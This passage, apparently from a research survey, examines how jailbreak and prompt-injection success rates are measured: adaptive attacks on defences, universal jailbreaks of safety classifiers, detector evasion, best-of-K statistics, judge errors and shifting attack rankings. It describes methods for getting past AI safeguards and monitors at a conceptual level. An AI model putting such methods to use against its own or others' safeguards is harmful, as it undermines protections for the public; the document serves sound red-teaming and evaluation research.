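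The static attack never worked on GPT-5 mini, even without a defence. If someone had added any of these defences to that model and run only the static test, they would have measured a 0% attack success rate that was not due to the defence. The adaptive search succeeded on 75% of tasks against the undefended model.

The table also shows that "above 90% for most" depends on the model, because no defended version of GPT-5 mini exceeded 81%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these figures, but they did not test this.

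They warn against using their numbers to rank the defences. They followed each defence's original set-up where they could, so the benchmarks, goals and definitions of success differ. For one defence, for example, they measured how accurately the model performed a task that the attacker had substituted for the user's. Even on a single benchmark, the order changes with the model. On GPT-5 mini, adaptive attacks succeeded less often against Spotlighting than against any other defence, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro they succeeded most often against it.

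People were better at finding attacks than the automated search. At least one participant succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans because it pools many people's attempts against a single run of the search. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the search.

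The study left out a promising type of defence, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so hidden instructions can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues excluded these systems because the attack would be certain to fail in most of their scenarios, and they add that the systems suit only a limited range of tasks. The results therefore apply to defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text, and much less to designs that limit what the text can affect.

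### Are unlimited attackers realistic?

One objection is that real attackers don't have large research teams and unlimited computing power, so a defence that fails against Nasr and colleagues might still stop nearly everyone who attacks it in practice.

They reply that they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Computer security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample resources, so that a test measures the defence and not the attacker's limitations. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone has, far more than a day on a cluster of rented processors.

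The data give this reply some support, since the attacks did not need near-unlimited resources. When the AgentDojo search succeeded, the first success took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

Still, the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A defence that turns ten minutes of work into several days will deter many people, and a verdict of "broken" hides that benefit. In the human competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. Participants still succeeded, but they needed far more attempts. The benefit was not consistent, since the share rose slightly on GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, from 1.9% to 2.4%. When the automated attackers targeted a filter, they could also see its confidence score as well as its decision, and an outsider might not have access to that score.

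*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search under a more realistic restriction, in which its only feedback was whether the system had blocked each query. The search, developed mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, produced universal jailbreaks against the Constitutional Classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier protecting GPT-5, using questions about biological misuse. The queries cost $330 for the attack on Claude's classifiers and $210 for the attack on GPT-5's.

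The attack was harder than those prices suggest. The method took months to develop, and it relied on a separate jailbreak, found by people, to get past the models' own refusals. The search needed 660,000 queries for Claude's classifiers and 800,000 for GPT-5's, and the classifiers flagged many of them. Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans and expect that an ordinary customer would probably have lost access, so an attacker has to consider the risk of detection as well as money and computing time. The researchers therefore recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns across many queries as well as checking each one.

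### Defences tested adaptively in 2026

Recent work on jailbreak detectors has followed much the same course as the work on image classifiers. JBShield looks for signs of an attack in a model's activations. Its reported attack success rate was 0% in some settings against token strings of the kind Zou and colleagues introduced. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) adapted the search for those strings to account for the detector and reached an average success rate of 46.2% on Llama-3-8B, with a maximum of 53.4%. Recalibrating the detector with more examples did not fix the problem.

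Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, did the same to four other detectors that read a model's internal signals. They measured how often an attack both worked and escaped notice:

combined success = ASR × (1 − TPR)

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of jailbreak prompts that the detector catches. The detector HiddenDetect caught almost none of the adapted prompts, and combined success reached 78% on Llama-2 and 90% on Vicuna. The formula for combined success assumes that prompts the detector misses are as likely to work as those it catches. If the changes that hide a prompt also weaken it, the formula overstates the danger.

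Each team then proposed a replacement that tracks activations across several of the model's layers. Derya and Sunar gave an attacker full knowledge of theirs, and the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and used 13 times as much computation. Zhang and colleagues report that their detector still caught 85% of prompts adapted to evade it. At that rate, an attack that succeeded 90% of the time without a detector would succeed 13.5% of the time.

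These results are much better than those of the older detectors. But in each case the designers of the defence also designed the attack on it, as they had for nearly all of the 13 image defences that Tramèr and colleagues later defeated. The tests also used fairly small, old models. Other researchers would have to try to defeat the new detectors to show whether they are much stronger.

An attack may be called "adaptive" even if the attacker did not respond to the defence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a dataset called Adaptive Red Teaming, for which Google's researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack once as part of a story. They had first tried a method that revised its prompts after feedback, but it did not do significantly better, so they chose the simpler method of rewriting once. The resulting prompts may be a good test of the probes, but they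 are a static attack in the usual sense.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the most extensive human test in this group. Its final system adds a first check on the model's activations that takes little compute. Testers from a paid bounty programme spent about 1,736 hours on this system and made roughly 198,000 attempts. They tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

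They found one such vulnerability after 30 hours of work, but no method that got answers to all eight questions. The system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its security did not come from refusing more requests. The trial on that traffic began on 1 December 2025, a few days after the date Davies and colleagues give for the classifiers they attacked, so their jailbreak probably worked on an earlier version.

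The result of even a test this large depends on who takes part. Participants in the bounty programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the previous version of the system in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

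## When can two success rates be compared?

Two attack success rates can be fairly compared if they estimate the same kind of quantity and do so accurately. Many published comparisons fail to meet one of these conditions. For example, a comparison may set a 90% rate from an attacker who had hundreds of tries at each goal against a 30% rate from an attacker who had one try.

### Two conditions

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) make this argument most fully in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They imagine a team that tests two jailbreaks on the same system and gets a success rate of 65% for the new one and 40% for the older one. The new jailbreak clearly did better in that test, but to call it the better jailbreak, the team has to generalise to goals and replies it never tested. The two rates are then only estimates of the quantities being compared.

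Three things define such a quantity:

- The success criterion states which replies would count as a success if an ideal judge assessed them.
- The distribution of goals is the larger population of harmful requests that the test goals are supposed to represent.
- The conditions cover the attacker's method, access and resources, including the number of tries.

Two success rates can be compared only if they measure quantities similar enough for the difference between the rates to be meaningful, and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Validity depends mainly on the goals and the judge.

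A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would not show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part. Similarly, testing two attacks on more goals does not make their success rates comparable if the attacks had different numbers of tries. More data reduces only sampling error. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points with 50 goals and 0.7 points with 5,000.

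Two success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing, and using the same procedure doesn't guarantee that. If a developer has trained a new model on the questions in a benchmark, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing on the new model as on the old one. Sometimes the procedures have to differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing for toxic speech in Canada, where English and French need different tests based on one definition. Similarly, the markers in one model's template may be meaningless text to another model, so a researcher may have to change the prompt to run the same special-token attack on both.

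### How extra tries raise the rate

Suppose that each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(success within K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one try, about 60% with 90 tries and 98% with 392. The whole increase comes from the number of tries, since p stays the same.

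This formula applies to one goal, and p usually varies between goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the variation matters. Suppose a test has 100 goals and an average single-try success rate of 1%. If every goal has a p of 0.01, an attacker who makes 392 tries per goal will reach about 98 of them. If tries always succeed on one goal and never on the other 99, the attacker will reach only one goal, however many tries they make. Putting the average p into the formula can therefore greatly overstate the number of goals reached, and never understates it.

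Feng and colleagues instead estimated how p is distributed across goals, using 100 tries at each. From this they predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the attack with the higher success rate at one try may not have the higher rate at many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text started with a lower success rate than another attack, ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by 15 tries.

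Predictions for much larger numbers of tries are less certain because they depend on the hardest goals, which we learn least about from a short test. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the simple power law that earlier work found in the growth of success rates, and fits a different distribution to data from five small open models.

A "try" can also mean different things. An attacker can reword the request each time, or send one wording repeatedly and rely on the randomness in the model's replies. Biroli's model treats the number of rewordings and the number of repeats as separate budgets. For illustration, suppose half of all rewordings always work and half never do. An attacker who sends one rewording ten times has a 50% chance of success, while one who sends ten rewordings once each has a 99.9% chance, yet both could report their result as a best-of-ten rate.

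*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that a best-of-K figure is meaningful only if the tries differ in some way. If the prompt is fixed and neither the model nor its defences involve any randomness, every try will produce the same reply.

Even a real success may be hard to repeat. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) resent prompts that had already worked once. At an ordinary level of randomness, the text prompts produced harmful replies only about 30% of the time on average. This hardly matters to an attacker who wants one answer, but a prompt this unreliable is far from a universal jailbreak.

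Papers also use the same name for different measures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the share of goals reached by at least one variant of an attack, while another uses it for the success rate of the best single variant. If one variant reaches goals 1 to 5 out of ten and another reaches goals 6 to 10, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

Researchers can sometimes repair a mismatch in the number of tries without running new tests. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives an exact formula for a goal with k successes among M saved replies. The probability that a random selection of N of those replies contains at least one success is

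1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success among ten saved replies, the chance for five tries is 50%. Averaging over the goals gives the success rate at N tries, so two studies that saved all their replies could be compared at the same N. The repair does not work for attacks that use each reply to write the next prompt, because their tries are not interchangeable.

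### 392 tries against one

Chouldechova and colleagues applied this reasoning to a well-known comparison from 2023. The Generation Exploitation attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its next token. Its developers compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search for token strings that Zou and colleagues introduced. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG.

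The two attacks had very different numbers of chances to succeed. For Generation Exploitation, the developers sampled eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and a scoring model then picked the most promising reply for the judge. For GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps and took one reply to the final prompt. A plain request with a 1% chance of success per reply would reach 98% under the first procedure and 1% under the second.

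Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would be fairer to take 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced during its search and count a success if any of them worked. The published figures don't show which attack would succeed more often under this test.

They also reran part of the experiment to test whether the settings themselves made a difference, using the same 100 requests and taking 49 replies to each at every setting. On the 13B model, the average success rate for a single reply stayed around 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). But the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings allowed more randomness.

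This is because higher temperatures lowered p for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others. Over 49 tries, raising p from zero to 0.03 increases the chance of at least one success from zero to 78%, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 still leaves success practically certain. The average can therefore stay level while the best-of-49 rate climbs. On the smaller 7B model, the single-reply rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings may have had some effect of their own there.

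### Asking again without a jailbreak

If an attack gets K tries at each goal, the plain request should get K tries too. Otherwise the jailbreak's measured advantage includes whatever the attacker would have gained just by asking again.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the number of tries matters, using the 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks on eight models by Chu and colleagues. That comparison counted a jailbreak as successful if any of about 50 tries worked, but it gave the plain requests only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

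The 83% probably overstates what repetition can do in normal use. It was measured at a temperature of 2.0, twice the highest value in the Generation Exploitation study. The judge was not the one Chu and colleagues used, and some of the 160 requests were not really harmful. Nguyen and colleagues sent clearly harmful AdvBench requests to the same model 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. According to the strictest of their three judges, 50% of the requests succeeded at least once, which is still a high rate for repetition alone.

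This baseline affects how some of the figures for the three families should be read. Zeng and colleagues reported a 92% success rate for persuasion on GPT-4, but they allowed up to 400 prompts per goal. A plain request that worked 0.6% of the time would have about a 91% chance of working at least once in 400 tries. GPT-4 may well have refused plain requests far more reliably than that, but a single-try baseline cannot show a rate so low. Struppek and colleagues' prefilling tests avoid this problem because they included a matched baseline of 115 tries.

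Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting both baselines. The single-try baseline shows how the model responds to someone who asks once, and the matched baseline separates the effect of the jailbreak from the effect of repeated tries. They also recommend keeping the result for each goal, so readers can see which goals the attack reached that the plain request did not.

### Goals that are not harmful

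A success rate is also misleading if complying with the test requests would do no harm. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, to break the usage policies of major AI companies. Without a jailbreak, the requests succeeded 31% of the time on the most resistant model and 52% on the least resistant. In a few categories the rate reached 80% to 94%.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. The adult content category included questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how subscriptions to adult websites work. They then checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline.

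A common fault was asking whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it. One request asked if the model could help create a chatbot for political advocacy, and Llama 3 replied with general advice that would be little use to anyone without technical skills. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. The choice of questions may explain much of these high rates.

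Harmless goals also make attacks look more alike than they are. Suppose that 30% of the goals are harmless and the model always answers them. An attack that succeeds on 10% of the harmful goals will score 37% overall, and one that succeeds on 50% will score 65%. The second attack is five times as effective on harmful goals, but its score is less than twice as high. SORRY-Bench has some of this problem because it includes mild requests.

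Success rates are also hard to compare across types of harm, because nobody has calibrated the requests for difficulty. If a test's requests about adult content are easy and its requests about hate speech are hard, the gap in success rates reflects the requests as much as the model. Zeng and colleagues found fraud easier to elicit than hate or violence, but they had only three requests in each category. Such comparisons make more sense if the requests are a sample of what real users ask, because the rates then describe how often each kind of failure happens in practice.

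### How judge errors change a rate

Let a be the true success rate, the one an ideal judge would find. A real judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Real successes make up a share a of the replies and contribute TPR × a to the reported rate. Failures make up the remaining 1 − a and contribute FPR × (1 − a). Adding the two gives

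expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear to differ. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies.

| | TPR | FPR | Judge accuracy | True rate | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 50% | 46% |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 50% | 60% |

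The judge more readily counts system B's replies as successful attacks, so B seems 14 percentage points less secure. Reporting the judge's accuracy would not reveal this, because the judge is equally accurate on both systems.

A judge's accuracy can hide its errors. Mu (*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, 2026) tested six judges on 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals. People had marked 73 of the replies as successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge, which Mu ran with a different underlying model from the original, was 85.5% accurate. Mu's figures imply that it accepted 55 of the 73 successes and 30 of the 257 failures. It would report a success rate of 25.8%, fairly close to the true 22.1%, although more than a third of the replies it accepted were failures. The rates are close because the 18 successes it missed offset most of the 30 failures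 it accepted, which might not happen with another attack or model.

A judge's error rate varies with the model whose replies it classifies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the HarmBench judge's accuracy on replies to plain requests ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Guessing would have scored 50%, because half of the replies in the test were harmful. These figures understate the judge's accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe way that Claude 2.1 responded for compliance, but rarely made the same mistake with other models.

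Judge errors accumulate over repeated tries, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly accepts a failed reply with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed tries is 1 − (1 − f)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with f = 1% would count 39.5% of goals as reached after 50 tries, even if every reply had failed.

That standard is hard for existing judges to meet. JADES, the best of Mu's six, wrongly accepted 3.9% of the failures among the 330 replies. At that rate, 50 failed tries would produce at least one false success for 86% of goals. The real inflation is probably smaller, because most failed tries end in plain refusals, which are easier to classify, and a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar replies. Still, a judge good enough for a single-try test may be inadequate for a best-of-50 test, so researchers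 should check it on the whole procedure.

If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

a = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and takes the error rates from a human-labelled sample. In the example above, it recovers the true rate for both systems, since (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 are both 0.5.

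*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes two limits on this correction. The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a one-point change in the reported rate would move the estimate by ten points. Using one model's error rates to correct another's result also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both models. Correcting system A's 46% with system B's error rates would give an estimate of 27% instead of 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring judge errors separately for each model and each attack.

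### The three families side by side

The table summarises the conditions under which researchers have usually tested special-token, few-shot and persuasion attacks.

| | Special tokens | Few-shot and many-shot | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The template and an interface that passes markers through, or an interface that accepts messages labelled "assistant" | Ordinary chat if the examples fit in one message; some versions need invented turns, a long context window or token probabilities | Ordinary chat |
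| Tries per goal | One to five openings in ChatBug; 115 in the largest prefilling test | One with fixed examples; three in PANDAS; over 1,000 scored prompts in a search | Five to seven rewrites in smaller tests; up to 400 prompts in the founding study |
| Helper models | None for a fixed opening; an uncensored model for tailored openings | A model with little or no refusal training, to write the examples | A model that rewrites each request |
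| Usual targets | Open-weight models, and some commercial ones through programming interfaces | Small open models and older GPT and Claude models | Open and commercial chat models |
| Usual goals | AdvBench and SORRY-Bench | AdvBench and HarmBench | AdvBench; insults and drug synthesis in the controlled experiments |
| Likely judge errors | Missed successes, when a harmful reply ends in a refusal | Little evidence; a reply might continue the examples without answering the goal | False successes, when a reply answers a milder request |

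Almost every row differs, so the headline figures for the three families are weak evidence of which is the most effective. The 94% rate for a special-token attack was measured on Llama-3, while the 81% rate for a few-shot attack with 20 examples and the 92% rate for persuasion were measured on GPT-4. The three rates also come from different judges and numbers of tries.

Zhu and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by testing MetaBreak, their special-token attack, and Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts on the same 440 requests and four models, with the same judge. Which attack succeeded more often depended on the model. MetaBreak had the higher success rate on Llama-3.3 (87.3% against 60.9%), and persuasion had the higher rate on Qwen-2.5 (71.1% against 45.2%). On Gemma-2 the two rates were only 3.5 percentage points apart.

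The shared judge made different errors on the two attacks. When the researchers checked samples by hand, the persuasive prompts had the most false successes of any method, because rewording a request to sound less offensive often produced a less harmful answer. For MetaBreak, missed successes were more common. Some replies gave the harmful content and then ended with a refusal or a moral lesson, and the judge seemed to overweight the ending. MetaBreak's true average lead is therefore probably larger than the measured 62.0% to 56.8%.

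The comparison also changed when the researchers added a filter that screened the user's input. They gave MetaBreak an extra step designed to evade such filters and left the persuasive prompts as they were. With Meta's LlamaGuard, the average success rates were 51.5% for MetaBreak and 47.8% for persuasion. With Google's ShieldGemma, they were 40.7% and 16.2%. The gap with ShieldGemma might have been smaller if the researchers had also adapted the persuasive prompts to the filter.

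### Which differences can be equalised

Researchers can test all three families on the same target model, with the same goals, sampling settings and number of replies per goal. They can use one judge and check its errors separately for each attack. They can also give the plain requests the same number of tries. These steps don't change how the attacks work, so there is little reason to skip them.

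Helper models are harder to standardise, because two persuasion attacks can share a rewriting model but a special-token attack with a fixed opening doesn't need one. If a helper model is necessary, it should be separate from the judge. Nguyen and colleagues disclose that Qwen3-30B both wrote their persuasive prompts and scored the replies, which may have biased the scores in favour of persuasion.

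Attacks that produce the same number of replies can also require different amounts of effort. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, GCG produced one final reply per goal after searching through 512 candidate strings at each of 250 steps, or 128,000 in all. Zheng and colleagues' search for few-shot examples scored more than 1,000 prompts in a single run. Prompts also differ in length. A many-shot prompt can contain 70,000 tokens, whereas a persuasive prompt is often a single paragraph, so an attacker who pays by the token could send many persuasive prompts for the price of one many-shot prompt. A comparison at equal cost might therefore favour a different attack from a comparison at equal numbers of tries, and researchers would need to report both.

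An attack that forges template markers cannot work through an interface that removes them, so access cannot be equalised without changing the attack. Jiang and colleagues could not run their format-mismatch attack on Gemini or Claude, whose programming interfaces did not support it, and they left those results blank. A blank can count as zero if a company wants to know what its customers could achieve with the attack through that interface. But if a researcher wants to know how the model behaves when its markers are missing, the result is unknown, and counting it as zero would make the model look more secure than the evidence allows.

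Rewording the request is also part of a persuasion attack, even though it can make a harmful request milder. The prompt therefore has to vary, but a researcher can keep the success criterion constant by judging every reply against the original goal.

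## How much do rankings change with the judge and the number of tries?

Changing the judge or the number of tries can reorder attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one attack ranked first of eight under two judges and last under a third. Two other attacks swapped places when the number of tries changed. Model rankings seem steadier, but a faulty judge can change those too.

### Eight attacks under three judges

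Nguyen and colleagues tested three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) on 50 AdvBench requests. Their attacks included persuasive prompts written with five techniques and the In-Context Attack with 20 examples, but no special-token attack. They also used four attacks mentioned earlier: translation into low-resource languages, DeepInception (a request for a story with nested layers), PAIR and GCG. Two more were AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts through a genetic search, and a rewriting attack, in which the target model itself rephrases the request.

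They scored the replies with a keyword rule, a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and a rubric judge. The rubric judge was Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives the average success rate across the three models.

| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
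| Low-resource translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-Context Attack | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation fell furthest, largely because many replies only translated the request back into English. No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier accepted most of the translation replies but none of DeepInception's, while the rubric judge did nearly the reverse.

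Persuasive prompts ranked seventh under the keyword rule and first under the rubric judge. That first place depends heavily on Vicuna, where the rubric judge counted all 50 goals as reached and gave each the maximum score. Across the other two models, persuasion averages 29% and DeepInception 40%. The judge is also instructed to choose the higher rating when unsure, and it wrote the persuasive prompts.

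Even the keyword-based success rate for persuasion may not carry over to other studies. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier test in which persuasive prompts had a 0% success rate on every model under a keyword rule, but up to 43% under a different judge.

The In-Context Attack did poorly under all three judges, and nearly all of its successes came from Vicuna. The set-up may partly explain the poor results. In the original study, twenty examples did not fit in a 4,096-token context window, and Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 and Vicuna with only 2,048 tokens, so the models may have seen only some of the examples. The attack also had one try per goal, while the persuasive prompts had five.

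The three judges did not always score the same reply. When an attack produced several replies, a separate model chose one for the classifier to score, while the rubric judge scored them all and kept the highest score. The table therefore compares whole scoring procedures, including how replies were selected.

Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment once and did not check the rubric judge against human labels. Two of their three models date from 2023. The drop from 96.0% to 2.7% is far too large to be chance, but attacks that scored within a few points of each other could easily change order in a second run.

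### Changing the number of tries

In the main test on Vicuna, scored by the rubric judge, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of goals with one reply per goal. Rewriting succeeded on 64%, but it ran five separate searches per goal, each with up to five rounds of rephrasing. When Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception five replies and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, the ranking reversed: DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

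The change did not isolate the effect of the number of replies, because rewriting also lost four of its five starting points. A rough calculation suggests that the number of searches was important. If one search succeeds 16% of the time and five searches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^5 ≈ 58%

This is close to the 64% that rewriting reached with five searches. For DeepInception, the same calculation predicts 85% from five replies, but the measured rate was 66%. We would expect a gap like this if some goals are much harder than others.

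Real attackers can choose how many searches to run, so neither set-up is the correct one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets where possible, which would show whether two attacks swap ranks and at what budget.

The judge also mattered in the test mentioned earlier, which sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times. With one reply per request, the attack success rate was 0% under all three judges. With 100 replies, it was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric judge. An informal reading of the replies put it at about 42%.

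Under each judge, this was higher than the best result from the eight attacks on Llama 2 (92%, 60% and 30%). The attacks had far fewer tries, so the comparison does not show that they are useless. But a table that left out the number of tries would rank the plain request first.

Some of the accepted replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. Because judge errors accumulate over repeated tries, wrongly accepting 0.7% of failed replies would be enough to produce a measured success rate of about 50%. The informal reading, which relied on one person's subjective criteria, suggests that most of the replies the rubric judge accepted were real successes.

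*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes how judge errors over many tries reversed a ranking of attacks. Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the letters of a request, sent up to 10,000 versions of each request and had the highest reported success rate. It fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of replies it marked harmful that people also considered harmful.

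That correction can be too severe. An attacker needs only one real success per goal, and a goal with ten accepted replies is more likely to include one than a goal with a single accepted reply. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several accepted replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

### Rankings of models

The three models in the first table kept the same order under every judge. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna was the most vulnerable, followed by Qwen3-8B and then Llama 2. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reports that two judges also ranked 79 models similarly. A keyword rule gave higher success rates than GPT-4o mini, but the rank correlation between the two was 0.87 (identical orders would give 1).

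Even with a correlation that high, individual models can swap places. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Haiku went from looking more secure than Sonnet to looking much less secure.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* found the cause of one such change. The study tested seven open-weight models with three to 14 billion parameters on 50 prompts from each of five families: direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, commands to override the model's instructions, and obfuscation. One judge was a rule that counted an attack as successful if the reply had at least 50 characters and no listed refusal phrase. The other was the model Phi-4, which counted an attack as successful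 if the reply's content was fully or partly harmful.

Under the rule, Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable of the seven models, at 40.8%. With Phi-4 as the judge, it ranked sixth, at 18.4%, and Mistral-7B ranked first, at 62.0%. At least 49 of the 102 apparent successes against Llama-3.1 under the rule were refusals that were missed because they used curly apostrophes, while the list of refusal phrases used straight ones. Llama-3.1 also appeared far less secure than the older Llama-3, which scored 16.8% under the rule, but there was almost no difference between them with Phi-4 as the judge.

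Phi-4 is not a fully reliable judge either. It was given only the first 500 characters of each reply, and it graded its own answers because it was also one of the seven models tested. Nobody has properly validated its judgments, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm than Phi-4 did.

Phi-4 rated 29.1% of all replies as fully or partly harmful, but only 2.6% as fully harmful. Counting only the fully harmful replies would move Phi-4 itself from fifth most vulnerable model to second. Obfuscation had the highest combined rate of the five families, at 62.3%, but only 7.1% of its replies were fully harmful.

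### The model that runs the attack

Many attacks use a helper model to write the prompts, and changing that model can matter as much as changing the attack. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used *MUSE*, a platform for running and recording such tests, to compare three automated attacks on six models from four companies. PAIR sends each new prompt without any earlier conversation. Crescendo begins with harmless questions and gradually escalates. Their version of Violent Durian applies pressure from the first turn by impersonating an authority or claiming urgency. Each attack had up to ten turns per goal. Plain requests sent once succeeded only 3.1% of the time.

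GPT-4o wrote the attack prompts in the original test, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote them when part of the test was repeated on 50 AdvBench goals. With DeepSeek-V3, the average success rate rose from 25% to 69% for Crescendo, from 69% to 83% for PAIR and from 25% to 40% for Violent Durian. PAIR had the highest rate with either model, but Crescendo with DeepSeek-V3 matched PAIR with GPT-4o. GPT-4o never refused to write a prompt, so outright refusals do not explain why its attacks succeeded less often.

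Those figures count only full compliance. Wang and colleagues also report a rate that includes partial compliance, meaning replies that are incomplete but still usable. On the full set of 200 goals, with GPT-4o as the attacker, the rate of full compliance was 28.5% for Crescendo and 27.5% for Violent Durian. Including partial compliance raised the rates to 72.6% and 36.2%. Crescendo therefore appears either about equal to Violent Durian or about twice as effective, depending on whether partial compliance counts.

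People also find it hard to separate full from partial compliance. When two people labelled the same 50 replies, their agreement on full compliance had a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on whether a reply complied at all was higher, at 0.69. The automated judge, GPT-5.2, labelled 94% of the replies that people considered fully compliant as such, but people agreed with only 58% of its full-compliance labels. Wang and colleagues deliberately included many borderline cases in this check.

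### Can a better judge settle the order?

A judge could be more accurate if it saw only the useful part of a reply. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, built one on this principle. It splits the reply into chunks and picks out those that seem relevant to the original goal. Two further checks score the selection for relevance and conciseness, and the software revises it until the combined score stops improving:

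quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness)

Here β sets the penalty for leftover material. A final step then decides whether the selected text fully answers the goal.

They tested it on what appear to be the same 330 replies from GPT-4o mini that Mu used, of which 22.1% were real successes. The published precision and recall figures imply very different success rates for the same replies:

| Judge | Accuracy | Share of real successes found | Implied success rate |
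|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard with a keyword rule | 77.9% | 0% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 80.9% | 25.7% | about 8% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 98.6% | about 92% |
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 94.5% | about 22% |

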